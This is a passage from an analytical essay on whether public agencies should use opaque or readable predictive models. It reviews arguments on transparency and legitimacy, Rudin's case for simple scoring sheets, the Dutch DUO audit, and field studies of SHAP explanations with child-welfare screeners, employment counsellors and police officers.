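Premise 4 concerns what the agency owes to the people it makes decisions about. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque models ask for more than human officials have ever provided. Nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling in terms of brain activity. People often don't know why they made a decision, and they invent plausible reasons afterwards. A loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by an applicant's clothes. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest.

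Psychology may explain why people demand less explanation from humans than from AI models. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a proposal by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide. If that is right, some of the unease about opaque models comes from overestimating how well we understand officials' decisions. The demand for explanations could still be reasonable, since people could instead ask officials to explain more.

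Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of machine decisions, but want these explanations to resemble the reasons people give each other, by saying which factors counted and what would have changed the result. In their example, a driver is told that they would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. For high-stakes work such as parole and social services, they also want regular independent reviews of how well the system performs, and they would apply the same standard to people. Their argument therefore supports only a moderate form of premise 4, in which an agency may keep the calculations closed but has to give reasons. Getting accurate reasons out of an opaque model is difficult.

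The comparison with human officials also overlooks that giving a reason commits an official to something, even if it was not the real cause of the decision. A caseworker who stops a benefit because the claimant missed two appointments has to reconsider if the claimant proves that they attended both. A supervisor can ask why another claimant who missed two appointments kept the benefit. A score of 0.8 alone gives the claimant no reason to disprove and the supervisor no reason to compare across cases. The score also usually informs the caseworker's judgment rather than replacing it, so the claimant faces the opacity of both the model and the caseworker.

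A single fault can also affect every office that uses a model. If a data feed starts recording dates in the wrong format, all of them may get bad scores on the same day, and an explanation in everyday terms is unlikely to reveal the fault. Zerilli and colleagues answer the general worry about scale by pointing out that a supreme court's ruling also binds a whole country. They conclude that higher stakes call for higher standards, whether a person or a model decides. This is a fair reply, but supreme courts publish their reasons and lawyers spend years challenging them, so the example supports demanding more openness from a model used nationwide.

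### Reliability and legitimacy

The state can make a correct decision in a way it had no right to use. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* argues that opaque systems stop citizens from scrutinising how the state uses its power over them. Its first example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, which used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students its evidence or explain how it was using the tool.

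Better accuracy would not have resolved the complaint. If all 1,400 revocations had come from a tool that was right 99% of the time, 14 students would have lost their visas by mistake, with no stated accusation to rebut. The other 1,386 would have had no way to argue that the government's idea of support for terrorism was too broad. That idea is a political choice, and testing how reliably the tool applied it could not show that the choice was a good one.

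Defenders of opaque models can reply that the official should supply the reason for a decision. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) describe a *Little Britain* sketch in which a clerk types in a customer's details and announces, "Computer says no." The scene would be even more absurd, they write, if the clerk turned the screen round to show the customer an incomprehensible algorithm. The customer wants a justification, and they argue that giving one can be enough for the public to see a decision as legitimate. The Danish caseworker who tells a founder that the signature is missing gives such a justification. But their argument is about whether people accept decisions, and people might also accept a well-worded reason that had little to do with why the agency singled them out.

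Pamuk's own proposal helps the defenders of opaque models more, although Pamuk does not offer it for that purpose. It calls for governments to justify the whole system to the public in plain language, including the moral and political choices behind it and who gains and loses from it. A government could do much of this without making the model itself transparent. It could say why it looks for fraud in new registrations, how many honest companies it is prepared to trouble for each fraud it finds, and who is responsible for that choice. Voters could then challenge the policy, though a founder whose company was flagged still wouldn't know what made it look suspicious.

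Someone who is only selected for a check may not be owed a full explanation. Customs officers sometimes stop travellers at random, and the only reason they can give is chance. Since people put up with a search that has no personal reason behind it, they could perhaps put up with one prompted by an opaque score. But random checks fall on everyone equally in the long run, while a model may keep picking the same neighbourhoods or kinds of family, and people who are picked repeatedly have a stronger claim to know why. The comparison also applies only to checks, since no one would accept a random refusal of a visa or a benefit.

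### Conditions for using an opaque model

The argument succeeds when an agency can meet five conditions:

- It has made a serious search for a readable model that performs as well. Asatiani and colleagues recommend this even though they defend envelopment.
- It has tested the model on its own recent cases at the threshold it uses, and it continues to test samples of both flagged and unflagged cases.
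- Staff can check the output before they act on it, or a flag leads only to a review that costs an innocent person little.
- The people who carry out the review have the time, information and authority to disagree with the model.
- An official can give the person affected a reason that would stand without the score, and the agency can publicly justify its choice of whom to check.

A model that looks for missing signatures can meet all of these conditions fairly easily. A fraud score can meet them if the agency uses it to choose which files to open and doesn't refuse anyone because of it. A score that by itself lengthens a prison sentence fails the third and fifth conditions, however accurate it is.

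Child protection is the hardest case because even a review can do harm. An investigation can frighten an innocent family, and closing the referral can leave a child in danger. An agency therefore cannot make an opaque score safe just by promising that a flag will lead only to a closer look.

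## The case for models that staff can read

An agency has little reason to use an opaque model if it can find a readable one that is just as accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that such models exist far more often than people assume. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin reports that she has worked on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and has never found a high-stakes decision that needed a fully opaque model.

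### Explanations that do not match the model

Developers often keep an opaque model and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that the simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, the agency could use it and discard the original. When the simpler model matches in 90% of cases, staff have no sound explanation for the other 10%.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's results but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race still mattered in their model after they controlled for age and criminal history, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If so, a linear model would fit it badly, and race could partly make up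 for the poor fit even if COMPAS never used race.

This argument does not cover every technical explanation, because a statement such as "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of an opaque model. Rudin objects to such explanations because a different change, such as finding a better-paid job, might be easier for the applicant, and the lender usually can't tell which change would be easier.

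### A score that staff can add up by hand

Officials often have information that the model does not use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Child protection teams whose model ignores the new report have the same problem. An agency could solve part of the problem by giving staff a list of the model's inputs, even if the model is opaque, but the list wouldn't show how much each input counts.

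A scoring sheet does show this. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more earlier arrests | +1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | +1 |
| Earlier arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
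| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man of 45 with six earlier arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 point, which means a risk of 50%. At 30 he would have had 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. A probation officer who believes the man has calmed down with age can see that the sheet already takes off a point for his age. If the man has also found a steady job, the officer can see that the sheet doesn't count jobs, but it doesn't show how much to lower the risk.

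The sheet also limits the choice of threshold, because it has only six possible totals. If managers lower the threshold from 2 points to 1, they also flag everyone with 1 point. If staff can see only half of those people, managers need another way to choose among them.

A machine-learning algorithm called RiskSLIM selected the items and points from data. It searches for whole-number points that fit the data well and applies a penalty for each item on the sheet. Rudin describes the same trade-off for lists of rules, where the algorithm looks for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

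share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searches like this can be very slow, but the CORELS algorithm took less than a minute on records from Broward County, Florida. It produced a list of three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list also needs less data, so staff have fewer chances to mistype something. Rudin points out that if they make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

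### Why a simple model is often available

Rudin explains these results using the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on the data is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model is right in 85% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is right in at least 84%. These models may use different inputs and disagree about individual people. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

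In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that the set of models that perform about equally well tends to be large when the outcome depends partly on chance. For example, two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day, and only one may reoffend. A complex model can fit such accidents in past data, but they don't recur, so it does worse on new cases. Developers then have to use simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Most predictions about clients and families involve a lot of chance, so this reasoning applies to much frontline work.

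*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that replacing an opaque model may be easier than explaining it. According to the paper, a simple model generally loses accuracy when it has to imitate an existing opaque model, but not when developers fit it to real, noisy outcomes. The imitation has to copy every detail of the opaque model's calculations, including details that don't help predict anything.

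On this argument, a good simple model is likely to exist but not guaranteed. The argument also raises a difficulty for agencies, because if two equally accurate models disagree about a company, the agency's choice between them decides whether that company comes under suspicion. Rudin regards having several such models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one they find easiest to read. The company's owner might still ask why the agency did not pick the other model.

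### How much accuracy agencies would lose

The best evidence comes from comparing opaque and readable models on the same data. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained three types of opaque model and four types of readable model for two public tasks. One was to find Portuguese pupils at risk of failing, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to find houses worth at least $645,000 in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors could inspect them. In both tasks, the best opaque and best readable models differed in overall accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

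Agencies with limited staff care more about a model's accuracy on the cases it ranks highest than about its overall accuracy. Bell and colleagues assumed that schools could tutor 25% of pupils and that assessors could inspect 25% of houses. Among the top quarter of pupils, the best readable and opaque models both had a precision of 77%. For houses, the best opaque model reached 85% and the best readable one 78%. In every 1,000 inspections, assessors using the readable model would visit about 70 fewer of the houses they were looking for, a loss that does not show in the overall accuracy figures.

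Data on Danish university admissions gave a similar result to the school data. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) predicted which students would complete their degrees. They measured how often each method gave a student who finished a higher rank than one who did not; guessing would score 50%. Rankings based on average school grades and choice of programme scored at most 64.6%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and gradient boosting both scored 68.5% with more detailed grade information. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, scored 69.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using any model at all, and an agency that chose logistic regression over the transformer would give up 1.1 percentage points.

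A small average loss from using readable models can be concentrated in difficult cases, where staff may most want help. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that settles 93.5% of cases with readable rules. Its accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower than that of an opaque boosted model, but its mistakes cost 9.1% more on average. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one of its two readable models could settle.

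Agencies also can't assume that one readable method will suit every task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to sort cases into two groups, as in deciding whether to flag someone, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably predict which would perform best. The study did not include opaque models, so it does not show how readable models compare with them. But an agency that gets poor results from one decision tree may get better results from another readable method.

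Searching for a readable model can be worth the effort because it can expose bad data. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York from records that went back to the 1890s. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on the same data, but readable models helped the team find errors in the records and correct false assumptions. These corrections improved performance more than any change of algorithm did.

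### Images and free text

Rudin's argument is weakest for photographs and written language. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so chance plays little part in the right answer, and there is much less reason to expect many equally good models. Rudin acknowledged in 2025 that extremely complex neural networks dominate both fields. A scoring sheet that gave points for individual pixels would not help a police officer compare two faces.

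In 2018 Rudin described a partial solution, a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might match a bird's head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow and add up the similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones researchers had built them from. Users can see which parts the network compared, but nobody can follow by hand how it calculates their similarity.

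Many frontline cases combine records with text. A child protection agency could use a scoring sheet for the family's history, but the hotline worker's account of the new report is free text. The agency could have staff answer fixed questions about the report and add points for the answers, though the score would omit anything the questions didn't cover.

### Readable models that staff misunderstand

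Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood readable models better than opaque ones. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one model of each kind, predicted the model's result for a pupil or house, and named the input that mattered most overall. On average, people did no better with the readable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree chose the input at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

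The participants were not officials, and they spent about ten minutes on the survey. Some also misunderstood the question about the most important input. The tasks did not test whether they could spot a faulty score or combine a score with other information, which are Rudin's main reasons for wanting readable models. Still, the results give reason not to assume that caseworkers can use a diagram just because they have been given one. A model's length matters too. Anyone can check a sum of five items, but few people could keep track of 130, even if each step were simple.

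### Readable models that are wrong or unfair

Australia's Robodebt system calculated how much welfare recipients supposedly owed the government. Asatiani and colleagues note that the algorithm was technically explainable, but it combined two incompatible data sources and so produced false debts. Neither staff nor the people told to repay knew about the mismatch. Following the calculation would not have helped them unless they also knew where the numbers came from.

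From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch government's education agency, DUO, used a scoring sheet to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming that they lived away from their parents. The sheet was discriminatory, but nobody noticed for more than ten years. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) includes the whole sheet. DUO's algorithm used it to assign points for the student's age and distance from their parents, added an adjustment in some cases, and multiplied the result by a factor for the type of education. A student aged 21 who lived three kilometres from their parents started with 65 points. The factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and 0.8 for university, so this student would score 78 in vocational education and 52 at university. The threshold for "high risk" was 60, so only the vocational student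 counted as high risk.

None of the items mentioned ethnicity, but students with a non-European migration background were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents. Holstege and colleagues used software to divide the students from 2014 into three groups without data on their origins. In the group with the highest risk ratings, half the students were rated high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the group with the lowest, the figures were 3% and 10%. The sheet scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

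Rudin argues that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model. The Dutch case supports this only in part. Auditors could trace the unequal treatment to particular items on the sheet once they had national statistics on students' origins, but someone without those statistics could have read every line and missed it. Reading the sheet also couldn't show whether the points were justified, and DUO had checked the true living arrangements of only a small share of students.

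Simplicity may limit fairness. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* proves within a formal framework that developers can replace any simple classifier with a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. However, the improvement could be tiny, and a more complex model, such as a scoring sheet with seven items instead of five, might still be readable.

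### An unstable label

People disagree on which models are readable. Even Asatiani and colleagues treated gradient boosting as explainable in 2020 but as hard to explain in 2021.

Gradient boosting is a way of building models, which can be short or enormous. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, use it to produce scoring sheets that a person can add up by hand. For classification tasks, their sheets needed 60% fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, an existing method, and predicted about as well. But a model made of hundreds of boosted trees that each combine several inputs would be opaque. An agency could test directly whether staff can read a model by giving a caseworker the model and a case file and asking them to work out the score.

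Asatiani and colleagues warn organisations to search seriously for a readable model first. Citing Rudin's Rashomon argument, they say that finding one is better than putting limits around an opaque model. Rudin would go further and ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, so that an agency could see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model. James, who led the Danish lab's team, did not say whether the models the team compared with gradient boosting included a scoring sheet.

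## The case for technical explanations, and how they fared with frontline staff

An agency that looks for a readable model may find only a less accurate one, as Bell and colleagues did for house inspections. With technical explanations, the agency keeps the opaque model and runs a second program that calculates which facts raised or lowered the score in each case. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable machine learning for public policy* that such methods don't change how the model is trained, so the agency doesn't have to give up accuracy to get an explanation.

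At their best, these explanations would give officials much of what they get from a scoring sheet. A caseworker who saw that a high score depended on an out-of-date address could correct the address. A job counsellor could discuss the reasons for a score with the client. *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* (2018) set out this hope for employment services, where job seekers would learn which factors contributed to their risk and perhaps what they could change to reduce it.

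### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is one of the most popular explanation methods. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the case's score and a baseline.

Suppose a fraud model uses only two facts about a new company. Fact A is that many other companies share its address, and fact B is that its director recently had another company go bankrupt. A company with neither gets a baseline score of 2%. A alone gives 10%, B alone gives 6%, and both together give 30%, which is 28 points above the baseline.

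To divide the 28 points, SHAP adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 − 2 = 8 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| B first, then A | 30 − 6 = 24 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |

The averages add up to the total of 28 points, as they always do, but they don't show how the two facts interact. On their own, the facts add 8 and 4 points. The remaining 16 come from having both, and SHAP splits them equally. A caseworker who sees one bar of 16 and another of 12 can't tell that either fact alone would have left the company with a fairly low score.

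Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software needs shortcuts. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports that an exact shortcut exists for XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. For many other models, the software can only estimate the contributions.

The baseline is usually the model's average score, which can produce surprising results. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) gives the example of a child whose three earlier abuse referrals lower the risk score, because the average child in the database has had more. A child protection worker might conclude that the model treats abuse reports as a good sign and stop trusting it, although it is working correctly.

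Overlapping inputs can also change the explanation. Suppose the agency's database records the shared address in two columns, and the model gives the same score whether one or both contain a yes. No company's score changes, but SHAP now divides the credit among three inputs, giving 6.7 points to each address column and 14.7 to the bankruptcy, which moves to the top of the list. Wan and colleagues warn that a protected characteristic could fall in the ranking in this way if the model also uses several inputs that depend on it.

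### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a small, readable model that approximates the opaque one for cases similar to the one under review. The software makes altered copies of the case under review and runs them through the opaque model. It then finds the weighted sum of inputs that best reproduces the resulting scores, with the closest copies counting most, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

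LIME's answer depends on which copies of the example company count as close. If it gives equal weight to all four (both facts, A only, B only and neither), it assigns 16 points to A and 12 to B, as SHAP does. If it leaves out the copy with neither fact, it assigns 24 and 20, which is how far the score would drop if the company lost only A or only B. Both answers correctly describe the same model, but a caseworker would need to know which one was on the screen.

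A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to a case that would produce a different result, and that change depends on the threshold. If the agency flags companies that score 20% or more, the example company would avoid a flag by losing either fact. At a threshold of 8%, it would have to lose the shared address, because the address alone gives a score of 10%. At 5%, it would have to lose both. A manager who moves the threshold therefore changes what staff can truthfully tell the company, even though its score and SHAP values stay the same.

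If an agency selects only the highest-scoring cases, the counterfactual also depends on everyone else's scores. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe methods limited to changes people could make, which excludes changes such as becoming younger.

### What an official still does not know

An explanation of a score does not show whether the score is right. In the invented example of 10,000 registrations, SHAP would produce a list of factors for every flagged company, and the contributions would add up equally well for honest and fraudulent companies.

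The explanation also doesn't show what causes the outcome. Wan and colleagues give the example of a job seeker whose score goes up because they are over 56. The explanation means that age raised the model's score, but a counsellor could easily take it to mean that age is keeping this person out of work. The real obstacle might be poor health, which is more common among older people and may not be in the data.

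The official also needs a legal ground for acting. A shared address might add 16 points to a company's fraud score, but many honest companies use their accountant's address, and sharing an address may not be a lawful reason to refuse a registration.

A defender of technical explanations could accept all this but argue that the explanations still show staff where to look. The caseworker in the example would know to check the address and the bankruptcy first. Researchers can test this claim by giving some officials only the score and others the score with an explanation, then comparing their decisions.

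### What agencies want explanations for

Amarasinghe and colleagues identified five uses for explanations, drawing on their work on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations. They illustrated these uses with a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct so that the department can offer training or counselling.

| Purpose | Who uses the explanation | Example |
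|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Developers | The score depends on a code that the department enters only after an inquiry, so the model has been trained on information from the future |
| Deciding whether to adopt the model | Senior officials | A commander sees that many past investigations raise an officer's score |
| Deciding whether to act on a score | Frontline staff | Internal affairs staff judge whether the reasons for a flag are believable |
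| Choosing what to do | Frontline staff | A run of stressful call-outs suggests that the officer needs lighter duties |
| Challenging or improving a result | The person affected | The flagged officer points out a mistake in the record |

They then looked for evidence that explanations help with each purpose. In their view, a convincing study would have the real users do their real task with realistic data, and would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. They found no study that met all these conditions and showed that explanations improved results.

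Two studies from outside public administration tested explanations on professionals, but both had weaknesses. In one, anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. The comparison group had neither, so the predictions alone may explain the improvement. The other study tested explanations on fraud analysts reviewing real card transactions. It used a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, although the true rate was about 15%, and counted every mistake equally, whatever the value of the transaction.

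The studies of public officials have similar gaps, but together they give a fair idea of how staff respond.

### Child welfare screeners in Colorado

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent about a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen reports of child abuse in a Colorado county. The county was introducing a 1–20 risk score like the one in Douglas County. In a practice session with the score alone, all three teams had reservations about it. One team said they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Another said a high score had made them look again at the family's history, so a score could prompt questions even without an explanation.

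The researchers then built a tool with several kinds of explanation. The main page used SHAP to list the factors in a case, with a red bar for each that raised the score and a blue bar for each that lowered it. Another page let screeners change some of the facts and see how the score changed. Two more pages gave general information about the model.

Thirteen screeners tried the tool on up to seven cases each, producing 73 analyses. The descriptions of suspected abuse came from real reports, but a computer had generated the accompanying records to protect families' privacy. For each case, the screeners decided whether to investigate and said which pages had helped. They named the list of factors in 91.8% of the analyses, a page about past cases with the same score in 20.5% and the what-if page in 16.4%. Nobody named the page that ranked the model's most important factors overall.

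Screeners normally spend five to ten minutes on a case and already weigh risk factors against protective factors, so the list suited the way they worked. But they feared that colleagues would take the what-if page as advice or as evidence of cause and effect. They also rejected a proposed page of similar past cases, because their agency discourages them from judging one family by what happened to another.

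Some of the factors confused the screeners. One saw that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the risk score, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. The model also had several inputs for age, so an explanation could show a large effect for a child's age group and almost none for the child's age in years. Zytek and colleagues merged such inputs and cut the list from more than 400 factors to the ten with the largest effects, with an option to see the rest.

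These problems arose even though the model was a regression, a type researchers usually consider readable. It had 461 inputs, too many for a screener to follow in ten minutes. The study is therefore good evidence about how to present the reasons for a model's output, but it did not test whether SHAP makes an opaque model safe to use.

The study also did not measure whether screeners made better decisions. The records were generated, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the decisions, and no group saw only the score. Screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it matched their intuition. When they thought the model was wrong about a case, they tended to disregard it altogether. An explanation that screeners like may therefore have little influence when they disagree with the model.

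### Employment counsellors in Portugal

The best field evidence comes from Portugal's national employment agency. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how the agency rates newly unemployed people as at low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. Counsellors then decide what help to offer, such as retraining or work on a CV.

The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. Counsellors in all six saw a rating and a probability from a new XGBoost model with 95 inputs. The 79 counsellors in three of the centres also saw six factors selected by SHAP, while the 77 in the other three did not. Each counsellor could accept or change the model's rating, then recorded their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed to check which ratings had been right.

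*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that the explanations made counsellors slightly more confident but barely affected the quality of their decisions.

A later analysis, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), found that some explanations did harm. It first identified where counsellors and the model disagreed in the 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. They disagreed mainly about higher education. The model tended to associate a degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas counsellors often lowered graduates' risk ratings.

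When the list of factors did not mention a degree, counsellors who saw the list were right about 3.5 percentage points less often than counsellors in the other centres. When it did mention one, the gap was 10.4 points wider, at about 14 points. Most of this further drop in accuracy occurred when counsellors changed the model's rating. In cases where SHAP listed a degree, or would have listed one, counsellors without explanations were right 15.6 points less often when they changed the rating than when they accepted it. For counsellors with explanations, the difference was 27.5 points.

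Wan and colleagues suggest that a factor that contradicts a counsellor's beliefs draws attention away from the rest of the case. A counsellor who reads that a degree has raised a client's risk may concentrate on why that seems wrong and overlook the client's age or time out of work. The explanation gave counsellors a reason to dispute the model's assessment but no way to check whether it was correct. It left out why graduates who registered at the centres might struggle to find work.

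This result is less certain than the number of cases suggests. The researchers assigned whole job centres to each group, and there were only six centres, so differences between local job markets could explain part of the result. The pandemic also began halfway through the experiment and may have affected some areas more than others. The analysis covers only one conflict, over one factor, in high-risk cases, which may be why it found much more harm than the first report did.

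The explanations also affected confidence in a way that had little to do with accuracy. Wan and colleagues (2022) identified seven facts that strongly influenced counsellors' ratings, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They compared cases where SHAP listed at least four of these facts with cases where it listed none. Seeing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the first group than in the second. The difference shrank to 0.03 when the comparison group included cases with up to two of the facts. These effects are small, but if two clients have the same risk and the agency can help only one, a counsellor might choose the client whose explanation sounds more familiar.

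### Police officers and other government decision-makers

A list of factors from SHAP can be hard to read, so clearer explanations might work better. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested short explanations in everyday language on 124 Dutch police officers. In an online survey, the officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. An imitation AI system recommended one of them. Some officers also received a reason, such as that robbers often escape by motorway. The researchers wrote these reasons with advice from police officers, so the reasons were probably clearer than any that software would have produced.

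The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. The officers completed 294 scenarios between them and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Recommended place | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The one officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, as its results are compatible with a change between a fall of 0.13 points and a rise of 0.40. Agreement with the officers' own judgment made a difference of about 0.38 points, and that effect was significant. Officers were also more likely to follow advice they trusted.

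Trust is a poor measure of success, however, because a good explanation should lower trust in bad advice. The experiment shows that a plausible reason did little to persuade officers, but its scenarios had no correct answers, so it could not test whether explanations help officers catch mistakes. Members of the public may react differently. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that any form of explanation increased citizens' trust, possibly because people appreciated the effort to provide one. A police force could therefore reassure the public with explanations that are of little use to its officers.

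The most encouraging result comes from *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that explainable AI, combined with experience, helped people detect wrong suggestions, though even experienced people missed some. The study asked people to make government decisions in three conditions: without an algorithm, with explicit business rules, and with machine learning. But business rules and a machine-learning model differ in more than how easy they are to explain, so isolating the effect of an explanation would have required comparing the same model with and without one.

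Experience may matter because people need to know what a normal case looks like before they can notice when a model's reason is strange. In the Colorado study, Zytek and colleagues also tested their tool with 12 people who had never screened a child abuse report. They reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One of them had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely, despite having all the explanations. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that whether explanations help police officers rely on AI appropriately depends on the officer, the task and the organisation.

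### Which purposes the explanations have served

Technical explanations have been most useful to the people who build models. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Its developers discovered that it gave low risk scores to patients with asthma. These patients survived more often because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care, which was missing from the model's data. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to treat first could have endangered them. However, the model was readable, so this well-known success also supports Rudin's position. The evidence that explanations help with opaque models is weaker. In one test, LIME helped online recruits find errors, but the researchers had planted the errors in simple tasks.

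Even so, developers risk little by trying these methods, because they can check what the methods suggest before anyone acts on it. If SHAP assigns great importance to a code that staff enter only after an inquiry, developers can look up when staff enter it and retrain the model without it. A caseworker with ten minutes to consider one family usually can't make such checks.

Frontline staff can still notice things that developers miss. The screener who questioned the missing dates of birth had found something worth investigating. Perhaps the county had little information about parents it had rarely dealt with, and the model had learned to treat the gaps as a good sign. The screener could not have spotted this from the score alone. But Zytek and colleagues saw no evidence that screeners used explanations to correct the model's logic. To benefit from such observations, an agency would need someone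 to collect them and pass them to the developers.

There is little evidence that explanations help staff decide whether to act on a particular score. The Portuguese experiment is the closest to a proper test, because it used real counsellors, clients and outcomes, and it found no overall benefit. Explanations may be more useful to staff who have time to investigate and who learn how their earlier cases turned out, but none of these studies tested that.

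Using explanations to choose what help to offer is more tempting, and riskier. Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used a tool called OTT since 2020. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how OTT estimates the probability that a client will find work within 180 days and shows consultants the factors behind the estimate. Consultants use it when they consider measures such as language lessons or a driving licence. A consultant might suggest paying for driving lessons because the lack of a licence lowers a client's estimate, but the lessons would not help much if people with licences find work sooner because they have more money or live in different places. To find out whether lessons help, the fund would have to compare similar clients who did and did not get them. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations lead officials to choose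 better help.

They also found no user studies of whether explanations help people overturn or improve decisions made about them. Researchers had tested the methods mainly on standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending. These tests can show that a suggested change would alter the score, but not that anyone could make the change or would benefit from it.

Wan and colleagues concluded from the Portuguese experiment that agencies should teach counsellors how the model works in general and where it falls short, and discourage them from treating its factors as causes. They also recommended telling counsellors how their cases turned out. Counsellors in the experiment were not told whether they or the model had been right, so a counsellor who wrongly lowered one graduate's rating had no reason to treat the next graduate differently.

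## The case for social explanation, and how it differs from technical methods

Wan and colleagues recommended general training and feedback for counsellors, which a list of factors beside each score does not provide. Supporters of social explanation hold that an explanation succeeds when a particular person can use it for a particular purpose, and that this usually requires an exchange between people. A call screener who has an hour to decide about a family needs a different explanation from a manager choosing next year's threshold, and the same list of factors is unlikely to serve both.

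### Explanation as an answer to someone's question

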